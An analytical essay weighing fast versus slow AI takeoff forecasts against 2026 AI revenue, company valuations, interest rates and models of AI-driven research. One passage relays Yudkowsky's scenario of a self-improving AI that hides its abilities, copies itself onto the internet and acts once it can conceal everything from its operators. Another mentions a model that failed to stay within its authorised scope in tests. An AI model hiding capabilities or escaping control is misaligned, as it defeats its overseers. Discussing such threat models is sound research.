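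That difference weakens the evidence against Dourado. AI has so far spread mostly through office work and software, where regulators have little control and errors have held back deployment more than regulation has. The industries he described have physical products and long approval processes, and AI has hardly been tried in them. If models become reliable enough to design drugs or run building sites, regulation could become the main obstacle there.

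### Developers who held back their own models

In 2026 AI companies themselves began to delay or restrict models for safety reasons, an obstacle that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had stressed. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. The commercial cost is hard to measure but seems small so far, because customers could usually buy a slightly weaker model instead. OpenAI's run rate stalled after September, but probably more because of its next model's weak reception than because of the shelved release.

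## What do the valuations of AI companies show?

In November 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion. Anthropic has yet to make a profit over a full year, and OpenAI has published no accounts showing that it has. Because a share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, these valuations reflect what investors expect the companies to earn.

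### From future profits to a price

An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would pay $100 today for a promise of $110 next year. Economists call the 10% the discount rate, and investors use a higher one for riskier companies.

Suppose a company will have $10 of profit next year, and its profit then grows 5% a year forever. Next year's $10 is worth $9.09 today, the following year's $10.50 is worth $8.68, and each later payment is worth about 4.5% less than the one before. The whole series adds up to $200. In general,

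value = next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate),

which here is $10 / (0.10 − 0.05). Profit in this formula means the money left for shareholders after the company has paid for new investment, and the growth rate has to be lower than the discount rate.

A company's value depends heavily on its expected growth. At 8% growth instead of 5%, the same company is worth $500. In early November, potential buyers of Anthropic's shares were discussing a value of $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which made the company worth about $2 trillion, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. With a 10% discount rate, raising the forecast of long-run growth from 4% to 6.25% is enough to justify that difference.

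Anthropic had sold the shares at $83 the day before, which implies a value of about $1.5 trillion. The price fell back to around $99 during the first day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the table uses that price.

| Company | Earlier value | Latest value | Value per dollar of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March 2026) | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $25 |
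| Anthropic | $380 billion (February 2026) | $1.8 trillion (November 2026) | $22 |
| Nvidia | $5 trillion (October 2025) | $3.35 trillion (December 2026) | $7 |

The last column divides each company's valuation by its latest revenue run rate. Investors valued Anthropic at about $27 per dollar of revenue in February, so its revenue has since grown faster than its valuation.

### The profits behind OpenAI's $1.25 trillion

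OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from unnamed sources, and the company declined to comment. The investors who set it had paid in $11 billion, enough for less than 1% of the shares. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

The table shows the profit OpenAI would need in its first profitable year to justify its price, if it pays its shareholders nothing for some years and its profit then grows 4% a year forever. That is slightly slower than the world economy usually grows in dollars.

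| Required return | Profits start next year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $50 billion | $73 billion | $108 billion |
| 10% | $75 billion | $121 billion | $195 billion |
| 12% | $100 billion | $176 billion | $311 billion |

At a 10% return, for example, a valuation of $1.25 trillion today has to grow to $3.24 trillion in ten years. The formula gives a profit of 6% of that, or $195 billion, which is about twice what Alphabet earned in 2024. If OpenAI kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need about $780 billion of revenue, nearly 16 times its November run rate. Revenue would have to grow about 28% a year to reach that level in eleven years. If OpenAI also sold new shares to cover its losses, leaving today's owners with 80% of the company, the profit would have to be $243 billion.

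These are enormous sums for one company, but $780 billion would be under 0.4% of world output by then if output grows 5% a year in dollars. So investors can justify OpenAI's price without expecting AI to transform the economy.

The price could also reflect a small chance that OpenAI is worth much more. Investors who saw a 10% chance that it was worth $12.5 trillion, and a 90% chance that it was worth nothing, would also value it at $1.25 trillion. We can't tell from the valuation alone which of these investors believe.

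### Tesla, Bitcoin and the money for data centres

In 2021, Christiano forecast that rising valuations would lead to a significant fraction of world output going into AI. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant valuations higher than those of Tesla or Bitcoin, which had both soared without much effect on housing or steel production. Christiano stood by his forecast of trillions of dollars, but thought accounting problems and a shortage of "smart money" would stop investment from going higher.

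Yudkowsky's examples show that a high price doesn't move resources by itself. When Bitcoin's price doubles, its owners are richer on paper, and the main physical effect is that miners buy more computers and electricity. A company has to sell new shares or borrow to turn its valuation into spending.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and $11 billion in November, and Anthropic raised $107 billion when it listed. That totals $240 billion for the year, about 0.19% of world output, though Anthropic hasn't yet spent most of what it raised. This is more than Yudkowsky's comparison with Bitcoin would suggest, but far from a significant fraction of world output. Most of the money for data centres still comes from the earnings of the big technology companies.

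Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February and Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its listing.

Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion for shares and OpenAI spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's revenue rises by $30 billion, although in effect it has swapped chips for shares. At $7 of market value per dollar of revenue, investors who mistook this for lasting demand would add about $210 billion to Nvidia's market value. OpenAI does receive the chips, but the sale is little evidence of what AI's final customers will pay.

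### Christiano's forecast about Nvidia

In the same conversation, Christiano predicted that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, even if the boom lifted its shares. He believed Nvidia was selling its graphics chips at ten times their cost. He argued that it had kept its lead because it hadn't previously sold enough of these chips for rivals to bother catching up, and that Google had closed the gap quickly once it tried. He expected that customers would eventually move away from Nvidia's chips and the markup would disappear.

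He had already lost this bet once. Over the previous year he had moved most of his Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said he liked the bet even more for the next year, and proposed comparing Nvidia with TSMC, which makes its chips. Yudkowsky warned that comparing two stocks is noisy and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would ruin this comparison.

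Christiano would have won narrowly over the next twelve months, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third, but over five years he lost badly. Nvidia was worth about $550 billion in September 2021, roughly nine-tenths as much as TSMC. On 2 December 2026 it was worth 1.9 times as much, according to figures in Jagran Josh's *Top 10 Biggest Companies in the World by Market Cap (December 2026)* (2026). Nvidia's value has risen about sixfold since the forecast, while Alphabet's has nearly doubled.

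Nvidia's markup also lasted. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025. This means its average price rose from about three times cost to four times. That is lower than Christiano's tenfold figure partly because Nvidia also sells cheaper products. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier.

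Part of his reasoning may still prove right, because large customers are moving some of their work to other chips. Wachter and Wachter base their estimates of 2027 spending partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to use Amazon's Trainium chips, and on Alphabet's contracts to supply its own chips to others. Nvidia's value has also fallen by a third since October 2025, and Alphabet overtook it in early December. But the latest drop, 7.8% in a day, is a poor test of a forecast about competition, because it came after Nvidia delayed a quarterly filing and disclosed a weakness in its internal controls, according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*.

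Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Nvidia's markup sounded "un-Paul-ish". Paul Christiano generally expects competitors to rush into any profitable gap, yet Nvidia kept a large lead for five years while hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake. The same might not happen with AI models, because their customers switch easily, whereas chips take years to design and Nvidia's customers have software written for its chips.

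### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Share prices concern particular companies, but interest rates should respond to expectations about the whole economy. In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that bond markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect what traders know.)

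People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. With fewer savings and more borrowers, interest rates should rise in both cases. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% and θ equal to 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 9% implies 10%. The US government paid about 1.5% after inflation on 30-year loans in early 2023 and roughly 2.5% in late 2025.

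Those low rates rule out less than they seem to, because a bond's price averages over all possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond repays, the world will be so rich or so ruined that the money is worthless to the bond's owner. That chance lowers the bond's price today by 30%, but raises its yearly return by only 1.2 percentage points.

| Chance that the repayment is worthless | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
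|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Rates near 2% are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider a complete transformation likely within ten years, but they are consistent with a fair chance of one within 30 years.

Critics also doubt the link between growth and interest rates. In 2016 James Hamilton, Jan Hatzius and two colleagues found that it was much weaker in historical data than economists usually assume. Most of the gains from AI might also go to a few owners, and workers who fear for their jobs would then save more and push rates down. The market might also be wrong, and traders have little reason to correct it. Someone who bets on higher rates can wait decades to be paid, and someone who makes that bet because they expect human extinction would not be able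 to use the winnings.

The interest-rate argument also makes share prices harder to interpret. If faster expected growth raises the discount rate by as much as it raises profit growth, a company's value doesn't change. The formula gives the same price with a 10% discount rate and 4% growth as with a 15% discount rate and 9% growth.

### What Wachter and Wachter infer from investment

Wachter and Wachter infer a 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity from technology companies' spending. They calculate that current share prices imply about a 4% chance of another jump of that size in each year after 2030. In their moderate scenario, AI adds about 30 percentage points to output by 2050, or around 1.1% a year. In the scenario they call the singularity, it adds 200 points, or 4.7% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, growth in the singularity scenario is below the 9% a year needed to double output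 in eight years.

Their model is also a possible answer to the interest-rate argument. In it, the prospect of these jumps raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about whether they will happen makes people want safe assets. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises more, by about three percentage points. If the model is right, interest rates could be low even when there is a real chance of very rapid growth.

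The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its estimate of extra growth by 2030 in the most extreme case is 58 points in the abstract but about 40 in the introduction.

### Effects that have already happened

Shareholders who feel richer spend more. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that Americans spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock-market wealth. OpenAI and Anthropic together gained about $1.7 trillion in value between early 2026 and November, excluding new money they raised. At 3 cents per dollar, that comes to about $50 billion a year in extra spending, or 0.16% of US output.

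The true effect is smaller because foreigners and other companies own many of the shares, and staff often can't sell theirs freely. Nvidia's shareholders have also lost about as much since October 2025 as OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders gained in 2026.

High valuations affect data centres more directly, by making finance cheaper. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI can raise $20 billion by giving up 1.6% of the company. At a tenth of that value, it would have to give up about 14%. Falling valuations make it harder to raise money. When AI shares fell in the autumn, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion.

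A crash would do more damage. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were together worth $12.9 trillion in early December. If they lost half of that, US consumers would spend about $190 billion a year less, or 0.6% of output, assuming Americans own all the shares. If the four biggest spenders on data centres also halved their investment, that would remove another 1.1% of output, though a fall in imports would offset part of this. The two declines together could cancel most of a normal year's growth.

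Lenders' losses could make it worse. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, and its suppliers are building with those promises in mind. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the suppliers would still owe whatever they had borrowed.

### Is it a bubble?

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The Korea Times reports concern that returns may never justify the spending and growing debt, and Hindustan Times reports that the US midterm elections raised fears of new obstacles to building data centres. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a firm that tracks new listings, said some investors may have bought Anthropic's shares mainly to avoid missing out. Talley Leger, a strategist at The Wealth Consulting Group, said small investors who buy popular technology shares on their first day of trading have historically done worse than the market over three years.

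The best reply is that revenue has kept up with prices. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, and investors now pay less per dollar of its revenue than in February. Nvidia's value fell while its sales doubled, the opposite of what happens when speculation drives up a price. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted by Moran, thinks the market is moving from buying computing "at any cost" to valuing what the computing produces.

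That reply is weaker for Nvidia than for Anthropic, because Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' capital spending. If those customers are overbuilding, its sales are part of the bubble. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from businesses using its models, but it would need years of further growth to justify its valuation.

A technology can also succeed after the shares of companies that rely on it crash. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001, but it was worth $2.75 trillion in December 2026.

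## Can large revenue before AGI be followed by a fast takeoff?

In September 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic about $140 billion a year. Christiano argued in 2023 that each tenfold rise in such revenue should make people more doubtful of a fast takeoff. But revenue that multiplies every year leaves little time for the slow takeoff he predicted, which requires the economy to double over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year.

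### Christiano's odds at today's revenue

Christiano supposed that on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to begin during any of the six tenfold steps in yearly AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion, while on the slow view revenue passes through all six first. The fast view then implies a two-thirds chance that revenue reaches $1 billion before takeoff, so reaching it favours the slow view by 3 to 2. The chance of reaching $100 billion is one third, which makes the ratio 3 to 1.

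| AI revenue in a year | Share of the fast view's forecast ruled out | Odds in favour of the slow view | Chance of a fast takeoff for someone who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| $140 billion | 69% | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 to 1 | 14% |
| $10 trillion | 100% | no limit | 0% |

How we count revenue hardly changes the ratio, which is 2.9 to 1 with the $87 billion that the two companies will probably book in 2026. The top of the range matters more, and Christiano was willing to raise it to $100 trillion, which lowers the ratio at $140 billion to about 2.4 to 1.

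Christiano admitted that no revenue figure could favour the fast view in the same way. If one person says a bomb will go off at midnight and another says it could go off at any time today, each hour without an explosion is evidence against the second person's claim. Christiano thought this asymmetry was unavoidable, and complained that people with the fast view weren't admitting that the evidence was going against them.

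On this argument, revenue growth makes a fast takeoff less likely, but it also brings the expected date closer if one is coming. Someone who still holds this version of the fast view has less than two steps of the forecast left, and revenue would cover them in about three years if it grew fourfold a year. That person should therefore expect takeoff within three years and put the chance for the next year at about one in three.

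### Steven Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who had raised the point about the translation industry, also rejected the argument's premise. He didn't think language models were early versions of AGI, so he couldn't use his belief in a fast takeoff to predict how much they would earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and shouldn't be taken to imply that every half-life is equally likely. To forecast language models' earnings, he would look at what they can do and how large the relevant markets are.

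Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is different, because it is also a claim about what happens before AGI. If ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI exists, then takeoff was slow, whatever AGI does later. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect the impact of other AI to stay below some level. They may doubt only that it could grow from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. In that case, $100 billion isn't evidence against them, but Christiano wanted to know why AI could reach the first figure and not the second.

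Byrnes suggested that language models could become as important as the internet or the printing press and then stop improving. This would be an enormous change by normal standards, but he thought it would do little to prepare the world for AGI. Early failures of such systems might not resemble the later, dangerous ones. Christiano answered that each year in which the models become more useful makes it harder to believe in a fundamental divide between them and AGI. He had raised his estimate, from 25% to 50%, of the chance that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation.

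Byrnes thinks AGI is the ability to work out how to do new things, rather than knowing how to do many things. In his view, language models could occasionally invent a useful concept or notice a contradiction in their own beliefs, but not reliably enough to keep doing so indefinitely without going wrong. He expected them to level off as assistants to skilled people, and a later kind of system to overcome this limit. Once knowledge of how to build such a system was widespread, he thought runaway progress might follow within two years. He added that he could be completely wrong.

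Today's revenue of $140 billion can't settle this disagreement, because an industry like the internet could easily earn that much. The kind of work AI does is better evidence. Coding agents now carry out whole tasks, which is more than Byrnes seemed to expect. But METR found in November 2026 that models still did much worse on work that requires judgment, which is roughly where he put the divide.

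### A prototype outside the products

The kind of fast takeoff Yudkowsky expected could happen even if language models keep improving. In his exchange with Christiano, he expected somebody to build AGI on purpose, as a research project. He thought prototypes would always be far ahead of anything a company could sell, so the decisive system would appear in a laboratory while customers were still using something much weaker. Its builders would probably see obvious commercial uses for it just as things began to go wrong.

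He sketched one way this might happen. A laboratory uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then lets the next version work on itself. The result is better at redesigning AIs, so the excited researchers give it ten times as much computing power. At some point it realizes it should hide its abilities, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and keeps improving there. He stressed that this was only an example of how an almost identical earlier system could have had almost no effect on the world.

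He also argued that the incentive to act can change suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing would wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted, but one that can hide everything has no reason to wait. Products sold by the first AI's makers would give customers no warning of the second.

Revenue is no evidence against a prototype of this kind, because nobody has sold it yet, but spending is some evidence, at least against a prototype from outside the leading companies. With four technology companies spending more than $700 billion in 2026, an outsider would have to find something that many well-funded researchers had missed. A prototype inside a leading company is easier to imagine. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its staff had a model that its customers didn't. But such gaps have mostly lasted months, and the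 unreleased models were improved versions of the ones on sale.

### How long world growth would look normal

A fast takeoff could happen a third way, without a plateau or a hidden prototype, if AI revenue grows so quickly that the economy has no time to double over four years.

Suppose AI revenue is 0.1% of world output and grows fourfold every year, all of it adding to world output, while everything else grows 3% a year. World growth is 3.3% in the first year and 4.2% in the second, which wouldn't surprise many economists. It is 7% in the third year, 19% in the fourth and 58% in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins after about four and a half years, in spring 2031. Output has grown by a factor of only 1.67 over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition.

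The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If it only had to finish before the one-year doubling ended, every growing economy would meet the condition, because a growing economy that doubles in one year has more than doubled over the four years ending with that year.

| Growth of AI revenue per year | Years until world output has grown 5% in a year | Years until the one-year doubling starts | World output's growth over the four years before that | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
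|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 | 8.5 | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 3.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 4 times | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 times | Fast |

The dividing line is growth of about 3.2-fold a year, and recent revenue growth has been both above and below it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate quadrupled in the nine months to September 2026, a rate of more than sixfold a year. Anthropic's growth then slowed to 8% a month, or 2.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If revenue grows in line with chips, it will be so close to the dividing line that the outcome is hard to predict.

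The calculation treats each dollar of revenue as a dollar of extra output. This overstates the output of AI that replaces other spending and understates the output of AI that is worth far more than its price. These errors affect the dates more than the result. If AI added only ten cents of output per dollar of revenue, the one-year doubling would start 1.7 years later, but takeoff would still be fast at fourfold growth and slow at threefold.

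The bigger weakness is the assumption of constant growth. In a 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic said that Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years. At that rate it would exceed $2 quadrillion by 2032, more than 20 times today's world economy. He argued that a trend is evidence about the future only if we know what causes it. Another participant replied that language models become more like AGI as they become more useful, so revenue in the trillions would be a sign of AGI.

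Most companies grow more slowly as they get larger. According to the investment firm ICONIQ, fast-growing software companies lose between a third and a half of their growth rate each time their revenue doubles. If AI revenue started out growing fourfold a year and lost a third of its growth rate with each doubling, then after four and a half years it would equal about 3% of world output and be growing 40% a year. That would add about one percentage point to world growth, and neither kind of takeoff would be close. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than this pattern implies.

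After writing the 2018 essay, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%. Nearly all of the increase came from cases close to the dividing line, and he still gave less than 10% to a sudden leap from a normal economy. He thought people and AI would produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would raise growth earlier and make takeoff slower. Others in the discussion thought working with people would add little once AI could do nearly everything. On that view, people are the bottleneck, by Amdahl's law, and the gains arrive only when AI can work without them.

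### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, and that rapid progress was making this more likely. He expects superintelligent AI to double world output in a year or less. A slow takeoff would therefore require companies to deploy weaker AI widely and long enough to double the economy first, which they won't have time to do if superintelligence is only a few years away.

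The arithmetic supports him. An economy has to grow 19% a year on average to double in four years. If it grows 3.3% and then 4.2% in the first two years, as in the fourfold case, it has to average 36% in the last two. AI progress can be gradual and still fail the test, because the test uses a fixed four-year period while the interval between weak and powerful AI is getting shorter.

Kokotajlo had already argued in 2020 that people should stop using world output to judge takeoff. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this point could come years before growth speeds up. The two events may require different AI abilities and may lag behind those abilities by different amounts of time. For example, an AI that is good at persuasion or hacking might let a small group take control before robots have built any more factories.

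His historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas and parts of Asia and dominated the oceans. World output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity, and it didn't clearly accelerate until the mid-nineteenth century. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison. The conquest also took two centuries, so it shows that power can shift before output does, but not that power can shift suddenly.

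Kokotajlo described two imaginary worlds in which the pace of economic growth doesn't match how much warning people get. In one, new AI products take several years to spread. Everybody sees the rapid progress and worries about it, but better AI arrives before the earlier products have affected growth, which then jumps from 3% a year to 300%. This counts as fast under Christiano's test, although people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government takes over a country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run. The AI gains control quickly but is too expensive to change the economy much at first, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as slow under the test, although the decisive change came with little warning.

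Christiano disagreed because he expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so a system could accelerate the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. Evidence on deployment so far is mixed. Claude Code became a large business within months, but most executives still report no effect of AI on productivity.

### Davidson's three years

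Davidson accepted much of this criticism in his *Takeoff speeds report* and distinguished how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects grow. Regulation could spread the effects of advanced AI over decades. It could also hold them near zero until an AI forcibly took power, which is close to Yudkowsky's forecast. Davidson still reports GDP, but he thinks economic signs may not appear until long after AI has dangerous abilities.

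Tom Davidson estimated that it would take three years to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he based this on *effective compute*, the number of calculations used to train an AI, adjusted for better software. He thought the second AI would probably need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though his range ran from ten times to a billion times. He expected effective compute to grow roughly tenfold a year for a while, which would cover a factor of 10,000 in four years. In his estimate, AI's own contribution to research shortens that to about three.

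Davidson expects the last stage to be the fastest, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. With a tenth of the computing power used to train the first AGI, a company could run about 100 million copies of it, each as productive as a human researcher. If doubling the quality of AI software takes four million years of human research by then, the copies could do it within a month.

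That conclusion depends on how much the work that AI can't do slows the rest. Davidson's model represents this with a parameter that he sets at −0.5, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for the steps between writing code and releasing software. The next table shows how much output rises if AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed.

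| Share of the work AI does instantly | Davidson's setting (0.67) | Amdahl's law (0.5) | Demirer and colleagues' estimate (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 2.2 times |

The estimates aren't directly comparable, since Davidson's covers AI research and the economy in general, while Demirer and colleagues studied software development in 2022–2026. But if research has bottlenecks as tight as the ones they found in software, AI would speed up research much less than Davidson expected until it could do nearly all of the work.

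Some of his other guesses now look too cautious. He expected investors to wake up to AI around 2034, and his median date for human-level AI was 2043. He defined the starting point by what AI could do after the companies using it had a year to adjust, which he said nobody could measure directly. If AI passed 20% in 2026, his three years would end in 2029. In the fourfold case above, that is when world growth first reaches 5%, his marker for something unusual happening.

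### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether the last stage is that fast depends on how much better AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- the improvement in algorithms from a given increase in research effort, which they put at 1, because both have been growing about threefold a year
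- the increase in research effort from a given improvement in AI's abilities
- the improvement in AI's abilities from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5, measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks

Progress sustains its own acceleration if each point on the index makes AI research more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

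At 9%, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points, which makes research about 0.6% more productive and leads to another 0.6% improvement in algorithms. The next round adds 0.3%, and the total, including the initial 1%, is about 2.4%. The table repeats this calculation for other values.

| Gain in research productivity per index point | Size of each round relative to the last | Total effect of a 1% improvement |
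|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4% |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5% |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11% |
| 15.4% or more | 1 or more | no limit |

This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky described with his nuclear reactor, but it doesn't fully support either him or Christiano. The feedback gets much stronger before it reaches the threshold, so the change would be visible beforehand, as Christiano expected. But the total effect rises very steeply near the end. Going from 9% to 12% less than doubles it, while going from 12% to 14% more than doubles it.

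*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion from a similar model. AI development can pass the threshold where feedback sustains itself before anyone can see progress speeding up, because improvements take time to work through each generation of models. Progress can also be rapid below that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff going from copying short snippets out of chatbots to having agents write whole files. But lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, for the same reason that extra code at other companies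 rarely led to extra releases.

Direct tests give weaker results. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimates that each further 1% improvement now takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on the March 2026 record, and they made only small contributions.

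*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. On that account, an early burst of improvements could fade once the easy ones are gone. It would also fade if a shortage of training data, good human judgment or computing power for experiments held up the rest of the work.

The acceleration could also stay limited to AI research. Researchers can quickly check whether a training program runs faster, so AI may become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at work whose results are hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could then improve faster and faster while economic growth stayed the same. In that case, the acceleration would not be visible in revenue or GDP.

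Revenue can still contribute to the acceleration, because companies spend it on chips, data and researchers to build better AI, which brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating within individual companies and could speed up AI without visibly affecting the whole economy. Christiano's account of investment relies on the same loop. The size of the loop is hard to estimate because companies still pay for much of their research with investors' money.

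Two of the economists work at METR. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration a very loose first draft and says none of the evidence for bottlenecks is strong enough to rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### The argument in 2026

In July 2025, experimental AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which neither system did. He had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on social factors and engineering effort than on smooth scaling.

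A participant in a 2026 forum discussion saw the broader result as a win for Yudkowsky, because highly capable models were cheap and widely available yet had changed the economy surprisingly little. He thought that if people in 2021 had been told that AI would win a gold medal and that similar models would be on general sale, they would have expected to know by now whether the four-year doubling was coming.

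Another participant disagreed. AI revenue was already about 0.4% of US GDP and at least tripling each year, which he thought was far more than Yudkowsky had expected. Christiano seemed to have expected AI revenue to exceed $10 trillion a year before anyone built an AI that could easily take over the world. The participant thought this was now unlikely, but he expected revenue to pass $1 trillion by then and thought $10 trillion was plausible. He therefore thought reality was closer, in proportional terms, to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's.

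Whether that is right depends on what figure we assign to Yudkowsky, who never gave one. If we assign him $10 billion, the midpoint between the two men on a proportional scale is about $320 billion, so revenue of $1 trillion favours Christiano. If we assign him $100 billion, the size of an AI companion industry that he said wouldn't surprise him much, the midpoint is $1 trillion, and revenue of $1 trillion would favour neither man. With either figure, Yudkowsky would be closer if a decisive system appeared at today's revenue of $140 billion.

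In another exchange that year, one commenter thought takeoff had already begun, because AI was better than most people in some areas and was speeding up programming and mathematics. Someone replied that Christiano had expected the most powerful AI to arrive years after AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year. World output is growing by about 3% a year. So anyone who believes that takeoff has started, or that superintelligence is only a few years away, is describing a takeoff that Christiano would have called fast.
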